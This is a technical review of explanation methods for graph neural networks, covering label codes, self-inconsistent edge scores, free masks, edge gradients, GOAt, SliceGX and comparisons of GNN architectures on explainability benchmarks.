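Such codes can therefore arise without anyone planting them. In the RBGV run listed for SMGNN, even the empty explanation encodes class 1.

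The results depend heavily on the design and the dataset. On MNISTsp, SMGNN's scores agree with the digit slightly less than random scores would (an AUC of 0.43), while GSAT reaches 0.83. But the training conditions weren't comparable, because for this experiment Azzolin and colleagues made both of SMGNN's penalties a hundred times stronger than in their ordinary training runs and left GSAT's settings unchanged. The result is good evidence that strong pressure for small explanations can produce meaningless ones, but weaker evidence that SMGNN is a worse design.

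SMGNN's scores on MNISTsp were also so low that the usual threshold of 0.5 could select nothing, so Azzolin and colleagues rescaled each graph's scores to range from 0 to 1 before applying the threshold. The marked background patches therefore scored higher than the rest of the graph, but their original scores may still have been low.

An EST rejection rate of zero does not mean that an explanation is informative. EST tests only sufficiency, so it does not penalize irrelevant extra nodes. GSAT, for example, passes on SST2P because it marks the whole graph, which leaves nothing to delete.

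It can also reject good explanations. Half of a molecule's atoms rarely resemble the molecules in the training data, and the prediction may change for that reason alone. This makes the MUTAG rates hard to interpret. Azzolin and colleagues accept these mistaken rejections in order to miss fewer bad explanations.

Researchers studying explanations for text had already encountered label codes by 2019. One remedy is to train a second network to predict the label from what the explanation leaves out, and to penalise the selector when that network succeeds. DIR has a similar mechanism but still marked punctuation on SST2P.

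### Scores that change on a second run

Mixing also makes an edge's score depend on the edges around it. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (Tai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when a self-explaining network runs again on its own explanation. The first run gives each edge a score $m^{(1)}$ between 0 and 1. The second run uses these scores as edge weights and produces new scores $m^{(2)}$, which often differ from the first even though the network's parameters are the same.

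This happens because these networks, like PGExplainer, score an edge using the embeddings of its end nodes. Weighting the edges changes the messages, which changes the embeddings and therefore the scores.

Suppose the score of the edge between u and v is $\sigma(s - 3)$, where $s$ is a message that v receives from a third node w. In the first run $s = 4$, so the score is 0.73. If the edge between v and w got a score of 0.2, the message shrinks to 0.8 in the second run, and the score of the edge between u and v falls to 0.10. Nothing about u or v has changed, so the high score in the first run reflected evidence from w.

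The scores that change mostly belong to edges outside the motif, while the scores of motif edges stay fairly stable. To explain this, Tai and colleagues hypothesize that edges fall into three groups. Some have a positive signal that keeps their score high, and some have a negative signal that keeps it low. The rest have no signal of their own, so their scores follow the surrounding messages. The signals should come from something that the second run does not change, such as the features of an edge's end nodes.

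To test this, Tai and colleagues ran SMGNN on BA-2Motifs and correlated how much each edge's score changed between runs with the average change in the scores of its neighbouring edges. When the size penalty was weak, the correlation was higher for background edges than for motif edges. As the penalty grew, the correlation for motif edges rose, and at the strongest setting it could exceed that for background edges. Meanwhile, accuracy fell from 95–97 per cent to 81 per cent. They conclude that a very tight limit on total importance deprives even motif edges of their signal.

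The correlation is weak evidence for the three groups, because neighbouring edges share an end node. Both edges' scores use that node's embedding, so a change in the embedding tends to change both scores, even if neither affects the other.

Motif edges may also be stable for a simpler reason. Most neighbours of an edge in a house are other edges of the house. If these all have scores near 1, the second run barely changes the messages between them. This explanation fits BA-2Motifs better, because all its nodes have the same features, so end-node features cannot provide a signal.

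The mathematical argument about the limit adds little. It gives a condition under which the total importance stays within the limit with probability $q$, and for this it reserves

$$c_q = \mu_c + \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{q}{1-q}}$$

for each edge without a signal, where $\mu_c$ is the average score of such edges. For $q = 0.9$ this is at least 1.5, although no edge can score above 1. Reserving 1 per edge would already guarantee the limit.

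Tai and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proved what causes the instability. The narrower claim, that weighting the edges changes the scores, follows from how these networks compute the scores.

### Self-denoising

The proposed correction, self-denoising, lowers the scores of edges that change between runs:

$$\tilde m_{ij} = \max\left(0,\ \big(1 - \eta\,|m_{ij}^{(1)} - m_{ij}^{(2)}|\big)\, m_{ij}^{(1)}\right).$$

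The number $\eta$ sets the strength of the correction. With $\eta = 1$, the edge whose score fell from 0.73 to 0.10 ends up at 0.27. A motif edge that went from 0.70 to 0.68 ends up at 0.69, so it now ranks first.

The method requires no retraining and adds 4 to 6 per cent to the running time. Tai and colleagues tested it on four self-explaining designs and four datasets. With GIN as the underlying network, the AUC against the motif improved in all 16 combinations. The largest gain was 3.9 percentage points, on a dataset of molecules with benzene rings. On BA-2Motifs, where the AUC was already near 99 per cent, it rose by less than 0.2 points. With GraphSAGE, the AUC fell slightly in one of the 16 combinations.

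These gains are in plausibility, and the results for faithfulness are mixed. On Mutagenicity, the share of graphs on which the explanation led to a different prediction rose from 0.4 to 1.2 per cent for a GAT-based design. Tai and colleagues attribute such results partly to the unfamiliar edge weights that the correction creates. A more basic difficulty is that, in most of these designs, the classifier made its prediction from the graph weighted by the first scores, so the corrected scores do not describe the input it received, which included the unstable edges.

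Checking for stability also misses some label codes. In the ideal version of the counting task, a second run on the green node alone marks green again, so self-denoising leaves the green node's score unchanged. A second run on the violet node alone marks green instead, and with $\eta = 1$ the violet node's score drops to 0.

### Explaining a frozen classifier

A post-hoc explainer cannot train the classifier to read a code, so the main cause of the failures on RBGV is absent. For example, suppose a frozen network correctly outputs 1 when blue nodes outnumber red ones. Given only a violet node, it outputs 0, so the violet node cannot be the explanation for class 1.

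However, the frozen network still outputs 0 for any single node that is not blue, including a green one. An explainer that looks for the smallest subgraph with the same prediction can therefore mark the green node in every graph of class 0. In graphs of class 1 it would mark a single blue node, which has a relevant colour but does not show that the network compares two counts. GSAT's explanations on RBGV look much like this. In one run, EST rejected 59 per cent of them, while the test that keeps only the explanation rejected 1 per cent.

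In their earlier paper on trivial explanations, Azzolin and colleagues show how little such a subgraph can reveal. One classifier checks whether a graph has any edge, and another checks whether every node has an edge. The smallest explanations for either classifier are the single edges when both output 1 and the single nodes when both output 0. Even a complete list of these explanations, for all graphs on which the classifiers agree, would not show which classifier made the predictions.

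The problem is smaller for motifs. The same paper proves that if a classifier outputs 1 exactly when some motif is present, every smallest explanation for that output is also a prime implicant. Such an explanation is therefore sufficient in the strict sense that EST tests. Most of the benchmarks Huang and colleagues use to compare explainers are of this kind, so label codes are unlikely to be the reason for PGExplainer's low scores there.

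A frozen network may also respond to a signal by accident. PGExplainer's soft masks give edges fractional weights that the network may never have seen in training, and some patterns of weights could push it towards a class without being evidence for that class. The scoring network could learn to produce such patterns because its training rewards any mask that reproduces the prediction. Running the frozen network on many larger subgraphs, as EST does, would expose some of these cases.

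Self-inconsistency should carry over more directly, because PGExplainer computes its scores from the same pairs of embeddings. Running the frozen network on the masked graph and scoring the edges again will generally change the scores. But a change is harder to interpret than in a self-explaining network, which is trained on masked graphs. A network trained only on complete graphs may compute odd embeddings for a masked one, which could shift the scores even for edges that matter. Tai and colleagues tested self-denoising only on self-explaining networks, so whether it would improve PGExplainer's explanations is unknown.

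## Ways to keep or recover the lost evidence

Explainers that work from the input graph can give two edges different scores even if the embeddings at their ends match. Researchers can also design networks whose embeddings preserve more information. But a new aggregator cannot help explain an existing network, because the network would have to be retrained to use it and may then rely on different evidence.

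### Free edge masks

For each prediction, GNNExplainer gives every edge in the receptive field its own adjustable number $M_{ij}$. A sigmoid turns this number into a weight between 0 and 1, and gradient descent adjusts all the numbers together to minimise

$$-\log P\left(\hat y \mid A \odot \sigma(M)\right) + \text{size penalty} + \text{entropy penalty}.$$

Here $\hat y$ is the predicted class and $P$ is the frozen network's probability for it. GNNExplainer then drops the edges with low weights. PGExplainer has a similar objective, but it computes each weight from node embeddings, whereas GNNExplainer learns each weight as a free parameter.

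Suppose the max-based network from the earlier example multiplies each leaf's message by the weight of its edge. In the star with two b-edges (edges to leaves of type b), the centre's evidence for b is then $\max(w_1, w_2)$. If $w_1$ starts slightly higher, only $w_1$ affects the output, so gradient descent keeps it high while the size penalty pushes $w_2$ towards 0. GNNExplainer therefore marks one b-edge and drops the other, whereas PGExplainer would have to score them equally.

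The starting values determine which edge survives, so another run may mark the other one. They can also lead to a worse explanation. Suppose either a single edge or a chain of three edges can support a prediction, and the chain's signal starts out stronger. The max then passes no gradient to the single edge, and the mask may settle on the chain. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their derivation assumes convexity, which neural networks violate, but report that the local minima they reached often gave good explanations.

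As with PGExplainer's soft masks, the network may respond oddly to GNNExplainer's fractional weights. Cutting the mask at a threshold produces another graph, on which the prediction may differ. GNNExplainer also has to repeat its optimisation for every prediction.

### Edge gradients

An edge gradient measures how fast the output changes when the weight of one edge moves away from 1:

$$\mathrm{grad}(i,j) = \left.\frac{\partial f(G)}{\partial w_{ij}}\right|_{w_{ij}=1}.$$

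One backward pass through the network gives the gradients for all edges. The network runs only on the original graph, so it never has to process unfamiliar masks.

Gradients can recover a count that a mean has lost. A mean-based network computes the same embeddings for a star with leaves {{a, b}} and a star with leaves {{a, a, b, b}}. But if the network divides by the number of leaves, the gradient of the centre's evidence for b is 1/2 with respect to the b-edge in the small star and 1/4 with respect to each b-edge in the large one.

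They also show how far an edge is from the node whose label needs explaining. Take a ring of six nodes that all have the feature 1, and let each of two layers add a node's own value to the sum of its neighbours' values. Every node ends up with the embedding 9, so PGExplainer must give all six edges the same score. Let $w_1$ and $w_2$ be the weights of the two edges at the labelled node $v$, and $w_3$ and $w_4$ the weights of the next edge on each side. The output at $v$ is

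$$1 + 2w_1 + 2w_2 + w_1^2 + w_2^2 + w_1w_3 + w_2w_4.$$

The gradients are 5 for the edges at $v$, 1 for the next two and 0 for the two farthest edges, which lie outside the receptive field.

A gradient describes only small changes, and Ying and colleagues object that it can saturate. Suppose a sum-based network computes $s - \mathrm{ReLU}(s-1)$, where $s$ is the total weight of the b-edges. With two b-edges, $s = 2$ and the output is 1. Slightly reducing either weight does not change the output, so both edges have a gradient of 0, even though the prediction requires at least one of them.

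Gradients also cannot distinguish every pair of edges, because backpropagation sends values along the same edges in reverse. Suppose a graph consists of a six-node ring and two triangles, all nodes have the same feature, and a sum-based network labels the whole graph. Every node then has the same values in both the forward and backward passes, so all twelve edges have the same gradient. Deleting an edge breaks this tie, because the ring becomes a path of six nodes while a triangle becomes a path of three, and a suitable network can distinguish the resulting graphs. GNNExplainer can also break the tie if its mask starts from random values.

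### When masks follow gradients

GNNExplainer's masks often contain little more than the signs of the gradients. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* proves that, for a one-layer linear network with sum aggregation and two classes, the best mask without the penalty terms keeps exactly the edges with a positive gradient. In deeper networks, the same holds for an edge if its gradient has the same sign at every mask weight from 0 to 1, with the other weights fixed. Raising the weight then always helps or always harms the predicted class, so the best value is 1 or 0.

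Suppose a network predicts whether a node has more red or blue neighbours by adding 1 for each red neighbour and subtracting 1 for each blue one. A node with three red neighbours, one blue and one grey has edge gradients of 1, 1, 1, −1 and 0. GNNExplainer turns these into 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0, so its mask doesn't distinguish the blue neighbour, which counted against the prediction, from the grey one, which had no effect.

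The paper tested this task on graphs of 2,000 nodes. GNNExplainer's masks had an average cosine similarity of 0.998 to a mask that marks the edges that have positive gradients. Running GNNExplainer again for the opposite class recovered the negative evidence. On a harder task with a four-layer network, where the label is the distance from an infected node, the similarity was 0.85.

The condition on signs usually held in the paper's node-labelling tasks, but in its graph-labelling tasks, almost every edge's gradient changed sign somewhere between weights 0 and 1. The proofs also treat edges one at a time, so they don't cover cases like the two b-edges, where the effect of one weight depends on the other.

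### Splitting the output into products

Lu, Mills and colleagues (2024), in *GOAt*, avoid optimisation by writing the network's output as a sum of products. Each product contains edge weights, a node feature and fixed network parameters. If an edge is missing, every product that contains it becomes 0. GOAt therefore divides each product's value equally among its variables. In an example from the paper, the output includes the terms

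$$10A_{11}A_{12}A_{23} + 8A_{11}A_{13}A_{33}.$$

The entry $A_{11}$ gets 10/3 from the first product and 8/3 from the second, or 6 in total.

For the six-node ring, the same rule gives 3.5 to each edge at $v$, 0.5 to each of the next two and 0 to the rest. These scores add up to 8, the output of 9 minus the 1 that would remain without any edges. The gradients add up to 12 because they count each square twice and count products such as $w_1w_3$ in full for both edges. Deleting one edge at a time gives scores of 4, 1 and 0, and also counts shared products twice. When the variables can only be 0 or 1, splitting each product equally gives exactly the Shapley values.

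Activation functions make GOAt approximate. The method writes the output of a ReLU as its input times a factor, which is 1 if the unit is active and 0 otherwise. GOAt gives this factor a share of the product, then divides that share equally among the edges and features that can affect the unit. Suppose a unit receives 5 through one edge and −2 through another. Both edges get the same credit for activating it, although the second made activation less likely.

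GOAt also gives equal scores to all edges in the graph with the ring and the two triangles. The six ring edges and the six triangle edges contribute the same total to the output, and symmetry divides each total equally among its six edges. The method needs a separate derivation for each architecture, and the paper provides them for GCN, GraphSAGE and GIN. A max aggregator does not reduce to a fixed sum of products, so it would need a further rule.

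Lu and colleagues measured how much the predicted probability falls when they remove the marked edges. On GCNs that label graphs, removing the edges GOAt marked caused a larger drop than removing those marked by any competitor at every explanation size tested, though Lu and colleagues took the competitors' scores from an earlier paper. GOAt's explanations were also consistent across graphs. On BA-2Motifs, three different subgraphs were enough to explain every graph in the house class. For the other class, the explanations suggested that the network assigns the label when it detects no house, without detecting the five-node cycle.

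### Input-based explainers on the motif benchmarks

Avoiding embeddings does not guarantee a higher AUC against the motif. Huang and colleagues' main comparison includes three methods that work from the input. One of them, DEGREE, is a decomposition method like GOAt.

| Benchmark | PGExplainer | GNNExplainer | Gradients | DEGREE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 0.999 | 0.742 | 0.882 | 0.993 |
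| BA-Community | 0.825 | 0.708 | 0.750 | 0.957 |
| Tree-Circles | 0.760 | 0.540 | 0.905 | 0.902 |
| Tree-Grid | 0.679 | 0.714 | 0.667 | 0.925 |
| BA-2Motifs | 0.566 | 0.499 | 0.717 | 0.755 |
| MUTAG | 0.843 | 0.606 | 0.783 | 0.773 |

DEGREE beats PGExplainer on four benchmarks, gradients beat it on two, and GNNExplainer beats it on only one. If lost information were PGExplainer's main problem, GNNExplainer should beat it on more benchmarks, because GNNExplainer's free masks do not depend on the embeddings.

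Tree-Circles fits Huang and colleagues' argument best. All its nodes have the same features, so many edges probably have similar embeddings at their ends, and both DEGREE and gradients score more than 0.14 higher than PGExplainer. But gradients tend to be larger near the labelled node, and the edges closest to a node in a cycle mostly belong to that cycle, so part of the gradients' high score may reflect only distance from that node. PGExplainer's much higher score on this benchmark in 2020 is also evidence against lost information as the cause of the gap.

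The gradient scores may not come from the same networks as the others. Huang and colleagues give standard deviations for every explainer they trained but none for gradients, and they cite the GNNExplainer paper for the gradient method. In that paper, Ying and colleagues reported that GNNExplainer beat gradients and attention weights by 17.1 per cent on average, but in the 2024 table GNNExplainer trails gradients on five of the six benchmarks. The results evidently depend heavily on how researchers train the network and tune the explainer.

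### Embeddings that preserve more

A one-to-one aggregator, such as a sum of suitably encoded values, would let PGExplainer distinguish the star with one b-edge from the star with two. If embeddings differ but lie too close together, an aggregator that preserves distances is a better remedy. FSW-GNN, which Sverdlov tested on long-range tasks, uses one that sorts the neighbours' values along several directions and encodes the sorted lists instead of adding the values up.

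Neither remedy separates the ring from the triangles, because FSW-GNN can distinguish only graphs that the Weisfeiler-Leman test can distinguish. They also don't prevent mixing, and an aggregator that preserves a distant node's feature more accurately may even make it harder to tell which node the evidence came from.

Wider layers provide more capacity to represent real-valued features, but they do not restore a count that mean aggregation has removed. Widening the network raised PGExplainer's AUC in the width experiment, but it also changed the model being explained.

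An explainer could also receive the embeddings from every layer. This requires no retraining and partly solves the problem of mixing. If a layer swaps the values 3 and 0 between two nodes, the original features still show where the 3 came from. The extra embeddings don't help with the two stars under max aggregation, because the stars' embeddings match in every layer.

The table shows which remedies can give different scores to edges that PGExplainer must score the same. Every column except the one on the mean assumes a sum-based network that labels the whole graph.

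| Remedy | Counts lost by a mean | Ring and triangles | Evidence moved to another node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free edge mask | yes | yes, from random starting values | yes |
| Edge gradients | yes | no | yes |
| Deleting one edge at a time | yes | yes | yes |
| GOAt | yes | no | yes |
| One-to-one or distance-preserving aggregator | yes | no | no |
| Wider layers | no | no | no |
| Embeddings from every layer | no | no | partly |

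Scores that differ may still be wrong. Deletion does best in the table, but in the two-b star it gives both b-edges a score of 0 because either one can replace the other.

### Explaining one layer at a time

*SliceGX* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses the intermediate layers to find where a prediction went wrong. It cuts the network after layer $l$ and applies the final classifier to the embeddings at that point. In the paper's example, a network that detects fake reviews labels a review correctly after one layer and wrongly after two. The error therefore appears when the second layer adds information from neighbours two steps away, most of which are genuine reviews.

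SliceGX then searches for a connected subgraph that explains the label at layer $l$. The subgraph must either preserve the label when kept or change it when removed, in both the shortened network and the full one. SliceGX ranks candidates higher if their nodes influence many others and have embeddings that differ from those around them. It also separates the nodes that supply evidence from those that only connect them to the labelled node, which addresses mixing directly.

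Embeddings still affect which nodes SliceGX chooses. In the two-b star, the second b-leaf adds nothing to the diversity score because it has the same embedding as the first. But the tests on the subgraph use the input, so SliceGX is not limited to what embeddings contain.

The classifier was trained on final embeddings, so the label it outputs after one layer may be arbitrary. The definition also requires the shortened network to predict the same label as the full one. The fake review therefore has no layer-1 explanation for its wrong label, because after one layer the network does not yet misclassify it.

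### Twelve explainers on eight architectures

If preserving more information made networks easier to explain, sum-based networks should do well with most explainers. Longa and colleagues tested twelve explainers on eight architectures and six datasets. Four datasets have graph labels that depend on planted grids, houses or stars. The other two, BA-Shapes and a task about distance from an infected node, have node labels.

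GraphConv and GIN both sum over neighbours, but for graph labels GraphConv was the best-explained architecture and GIN was the hardest to explain. GIN came last in both plausibility and fidelity on three of the four graph datasets. For node labels, however, GIN had the best fidelity, and GraphSAGE, which used a mean, had the best plausibility.

GraphConv and GIN were very similar in the study by Longa and colleagues, who gave GIN's inner network only one layer. The main difference is that GraphConv has separate weights for a node's own vector and for the sum over its neighbours. Both models sum over neighbours, so the aggregator cannot explain why one came first and the other last. Separate weights might reduce mixing by keeping a node's own evidence apart from its neighbours' evidence, but the study did not test this. A GIN with a one-layer inner network is also not guaranteed to be one-to-one.

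The comparison excludes the networks that lose the most information, because it only includes networks that reached 95 per cent training accuracy. GraphSAGE and GAT did not reach this threshold on the three graph datasets without informative features, because networks that average identical features cannot learn these tasks.

GCN can distinguish some nodes with identical features because it weights neighbours by their degrees. On a path of three nodes that all have the feature 1, its aggregation gives about 1.15 at the centre and 0.91 at the ends, whereas a plain mean gives 1 everywhere. GCN was also, on average, the easiest architecture to explain when predicting graph labels. Longa and colleagues suggest that its simple message passing may be the reason. They also suggest that GIN may be harder to explain because researchers developed and tested most explainers on GCNs.

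Input-based explainers did well overall. On average, SubgraphX did best for graph labels and GNNExplainer did best for node labels. The GNNExplainer result is hard to reconcile with its low scores in Huang and colleagues' table. But the highest plausibility for node labels came from Grad-CAM, which uses the final node embeddings.

### Why a sum can lower measured fidelity

Longa and colleagues also report that sum aggregation in the readout (not over neighbours) often lowers fidelity. An explanation has fewer nodes than the full graph, so the sum of its node embeddings is usually smaller, and the classifier may not have been trained on sums that small.

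Suppose a graph has a 16-node star whose nodes each add 1 to the total and 24 background nodes that each add 0.5. The total is 28, and the network predicts the star's class if the total exceeds 20. The star alone gives 16, so removing the background changes the prediction even if the explainer has marked exactly the right nodes. With a mean readout, removing the background would raise the value from 0.7 to 1, which can make an explanation look better than it is.

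The evidence comes from the Stars dataset, where the label depends on whether a graph contains one, two, or three to four stars. No network reached 95 per cent accuracy with a mean readout on this dataset, so all of them used a sum. There is therefore no comparison of the two readouts on the same task.

Longa and colleagues ran the trained networks on one, two, three and four stars without any background. Every network predicted the class for three or four stars, however many stars it was given. A smaller total could cause this if that class is the network's default. The networks may instead weigh the stars against the background, in which case an explanation containing only the stars is incomplete.

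One could distinguish these possibilities by replacing the background instead of deleting it. If the prediction stays the same with a new background of similar size, the low score was caused by the measure. If the prediction changes, the explanation left out something that the network used. Without such a test, low fidelity with sum aggregation is not good evidence that sum-based networks have worse explanations.

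The readout cannot explain GIN's poor results either. GIN came last on the three graph datasets where the networks used a mean readout, but not on Stars. Its plausibility was also low, and plausibility is measured by comparing the explanation with the motif, without running the network on a smaller graph.

### A test on protein networks

*Influence of graph neural network architecture on explainability of protein-protein interaction networks* (Janczak, 2024) compared GIN, GCN and GraphSAGE using one explainer based on GNNExplainer. Janczak trained each architecture ten times to classify cancer data, then measured faithfulness by randomly altering the features of proteins the explainer had marked as unimportant and checking whether the prediction stayed the same. It did in 88 per cent of cases for GIN, 77 for GCN and 90 for GraphSAGE.

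This bachelor's thesis offers little evidence about aggregation, partly because the networks differed in accuracy, from an average of 61 per cent for GCN to 87 per cent for GraphSAGE. More importantly, every sample has the same proteins and edges, and only the features vary. Each protein therefore has the same number of neighbours in every sample, so taking a mean loses no count that could distinguish one sample from another.

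Janczak also concludes that GIN gives the most concise explanations, because it has the highest sparsity score. In the thesis, this score is the entropy of the mask, which is higher when importance is spread over more nodes. Unless the software reverses the scale, GIN's explanations were the least concise of the three.
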